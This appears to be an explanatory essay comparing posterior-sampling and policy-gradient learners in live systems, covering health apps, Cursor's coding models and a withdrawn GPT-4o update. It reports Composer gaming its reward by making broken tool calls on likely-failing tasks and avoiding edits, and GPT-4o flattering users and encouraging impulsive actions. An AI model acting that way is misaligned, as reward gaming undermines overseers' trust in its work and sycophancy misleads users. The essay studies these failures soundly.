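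The first extension, BB-GLM, lets each version's rate vary from day to day and learns how much it varies. It explored for longer, then moved most visitors to the better version. Forcing equal traffic for the first ten days was simpler and also prevented the early mistake. Without a stopping rule, the logistic model's average reward was volatile but among the best. With a stopping rule, it was the worst by far. Most of the harm therefore came from acting permanently on an overconfident posterior.

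In the second case, both rates fell for 20 days and then rose for 30, staying one percentage point apart throughout. The logistic learner showed mostly the worse version while rates were high and tried the better one only after they had dropped. The worse version had a rate of 20% on day 1 and the better one 13% on day 17, so a model with fixed rates attributes the high early rates to the worse version itself. BB-GLM treated the drift as noise and was slow to settle on a version. A model that let each rate drift separately adapted faster, but its estimate of the gap stayed volatile. The last extension, BB-Coint, which assumes that the versions drift together, made the most stable choices. However, all three extensions earned similar rewards, and only the logistic model did clearly worse.

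Drift can also mislead a learner when designers add versions during a test. Sweeney and colleagues added exact copies of one version on days 10, 20 and 30 while rates were rising by half a percentage point a day. With equal traffic, by day 40 the original would average about 21% and the last copy about 28%, even though both have the same rate on any given day. BB-GLM favored each new copy, while BB-Coint soon ruled each one out.

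BB-Coint had an advantage in these tests because the simulated versions did drift together, as the method assumes. A policy gradient learner with a score for each version would not need that assumption, since its expected update depends on the current gap. Sweeney and colleagues did not test such a learner.

### Health apps and a wrong baseline

Thompson sampling is the most common learner in trials of digital health interventions, according to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025). One of the best documented of these interventions is HeartSteps, a phone app that decides five times a day whether to suggest a walk. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the 30 minutes after each decision. That number depends heavily on things the app can't observe, so any model of how much people walk without a suggestion is likely to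 be wrong.

The designers' answer was action-centering, which *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) had introduced. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the version used in the app's second trial. Let A be 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the probability with which the learner chose to send it. Leaving out a further term that reduces noise, the model is

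reward = baseline + (A − π) × effect of a suggestion + noise.

An ordinary model would use A instead of A − π. Suppose a suggestion always adds 20 steps, half the decisions happen in the morning and half in the evening, and the learner wrongly assumes the same baseline for both.

| Time | Probability of sending | Steps without a suggestion | Steps with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.2 | 100 | 120 |
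| Evening | 0.8 | 300 | 320 |

The person averages 280 steps after a suggestion and 140 without one, because most suggestions come in the evening. An ordinary model with a constant baseline therefore estimates the effect as 140. The centered model multiplies the steps by A − π before averaging. For the morning this gives

0.2 × 0.8 × 120 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 3.2,

and the evening also gives 3.2, because the baseline cancels in both. Dividing by the average of (A − π)², which is 0.16, gives the correct effect of 20.

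This is closely related to policy gradient. For a softmax policy with two actions, A − π is the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the log-odds of sending. Multiplying it by the reward gives the score-function estimate, and 3.2 is the true policy gradient at each time of day. A posterior learner can therefore have the same protection against a wrong baseline as a policy gradient learner, as long as it chooses actions at random with known probabilities. It is not protected against a wrong model of the effect itself, so if the effect is not linear in the chosen features, the learner gets only a linear approximation.

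The evidence that action-centering helps in practice is limited. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* replayed data from the first HeartSteps study and estimated that the centered learner would raise step counts by 3.9% over non-adaptive randomization, compared with 1.6% for standard Thompson sampling. Liao and colleagues simulated the 37 people in that study, and their learner earned more reward than standard Thompson sampling for 29 of them. But their learner also estimated how today's suggestions make later ones less effective. That estimate probably explains much of the gain, because the simulator generated rewards with the same linear baseline features that the standard learner used.

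In the live pilot, seven of the eight participants walked more after the suggestions began, and the average increase across all eight was 125 steps per half hour. Liao and colleagues compared their step counts only with those from each person's first week, before the app was installed, so the novelty of the app, its other prompts or the weather could explain some or all of the increase.

The pilot also exposed weaknesses in the learner. One participant's estimated effect fell below zero, yet the app still sent suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Another participant began responding less around July 10, but the probability of a suggestion didn't start to fall until about July 16. The part of the model that represented burden reacted too slowly, and action-centering doesn't correct that part.

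HeartSteps also kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8. In the self-confirming regime that Dai and colleagues describe, Thompson sampling stops trying the action that could correct it. Limits on the probabilities keep both actions in the data, although a wrong model may still produce wrong estimates from that data. The drawback is that the app must sometimes send a suggestion that seems useless.

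The assumptions can fail again when designers reuse a system. The population, technology and interventions all changed over four HeartSteps deployments. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still lists learners that degrade gracefully under wrong assumptions as an open need. *BFTS* (2026) tests a richer reward model for apps like HeartSteps, built from many decision trees, but only on benchmarks and data from an earlier trial.

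### Checking whether a health app learned

Regret cannot be measured in a live trial because nobody knows the best policy. Designers can check whether the learner's estimates move steadily in one direction, but chance can also produce such trends. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses HeartSteps data from 91 people to develop a test of whether chance could explain an apparent pattern. The test reruns the learner many times in simulations where the pattern has no real basis and measures how often it still appears.

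*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to Oralytics, an app that decides twice a day whether to send a toothbrushing prompt. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each and produced usable data for 72 of them. The learner was a form of Thompson sampling with action-centering.

Its reward model was wrong in at least two ways. It assumed normally distributed noise, but about 48% of the brushing scores were zero. The assumed variance of 3,878 was still close to the average variance of each participant's scores, which was 3,883. The designers also used one model for everyone, despite expecting people to respond differently, because each person supplied only 140 decisions. In simulations fitted to the trial data, the shared model gave an average score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for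 separate models. Sharing a model therefore seems to have done no harm, and it may have helped slightly by reducing noise.

The learner estimated that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. Compared with 500 simulations that had no such effect, this pattern looked unlikely to be chance. A similar trend for morning prompts among people who had received more prompts looked like chance. The test shows that the learner found real differences in some situations, but the trial did not compare it with another learner.

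A separate paper by Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describes how the team monitored the system. Red alerts covered threats to participants or to the trial's data, such as sending far too many prompts. Yellow alerts covered problems that stopped the learner from personalizing, and green alerts covered problems to document for later analysis. If the learner failed to produce a schedule, the system sent prompts with probability 0.5. It also left malformed data out of updates.

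These precautions proved useful when the learner's software went down in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones reverted to earlier schedules. But the alerts were mainly designed to catch engineering faults, and a wrong reward model can run without any software error. Detecting one requires checks like those of Sweeney and colleagues.

### Policy gradient in software products

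The code editor Cursor uses policy gradient to train the model behind Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.25.

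Cursor trains its suggestion policy directly on what users do, rather than fitting a separate model of acceptance and hiding suggestions with a low predicted chance of being accepted. The gradient estimate is only valid for suggestions drawn from the current policy, so the company has to keep releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

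The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, these figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the change was a drop in rejected ones, which the reward was meant to produce. However, Jackson and colleagues did not compare the model with one that predicts acceptance, or separate the effect of the training method from other differences between the two models. Acceptance is also an imperfect goal. GitHub, which makes a rival product, warns in *The road to better completions* that focusing on acceptance can favor many short, simple suggestions.

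Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported an A/B test, in which different users received different versions of the model. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response delays also fell by 10.3%, which alone could have made users happier. The report gives no margins of error.

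During training, Composer also learned to exploit two mistakes in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Discarded examples contributed nothing to the update, so a broken call on a difficult task avoided a reward that might average −0.6. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted them as failures. The other mistake rewarded Composer for asking questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate fell sharply before Cursor changed the reward. A posterior learner that maximized the same rewards would have had the same incentives.

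*AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of the shopping platform Taobao and learns from clicks through GRPO, a policy gradient method. Over 30 days, orders attributed to the feature rose by 10.31%, but this result reflects the whole system. In a separate ten-day test, the system consistently had a higher click rate with daily updates than without them. This is good evidence that continued learning helped, at least by click rate, the measure the model was trained on.

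### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

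Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. In an invented example, the main signal scores the candid answer at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 10%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Any learner that maximizes the combined score will then favor flattery, so the failure comes from the wrong signal and is little evidence about the update rule.

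The usual tests did not catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it had the same weakness as the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

The cause is not entirely certain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no test of the same update without the new reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that concerns about a model's behavior could now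 block a launch even when user ratings were good.
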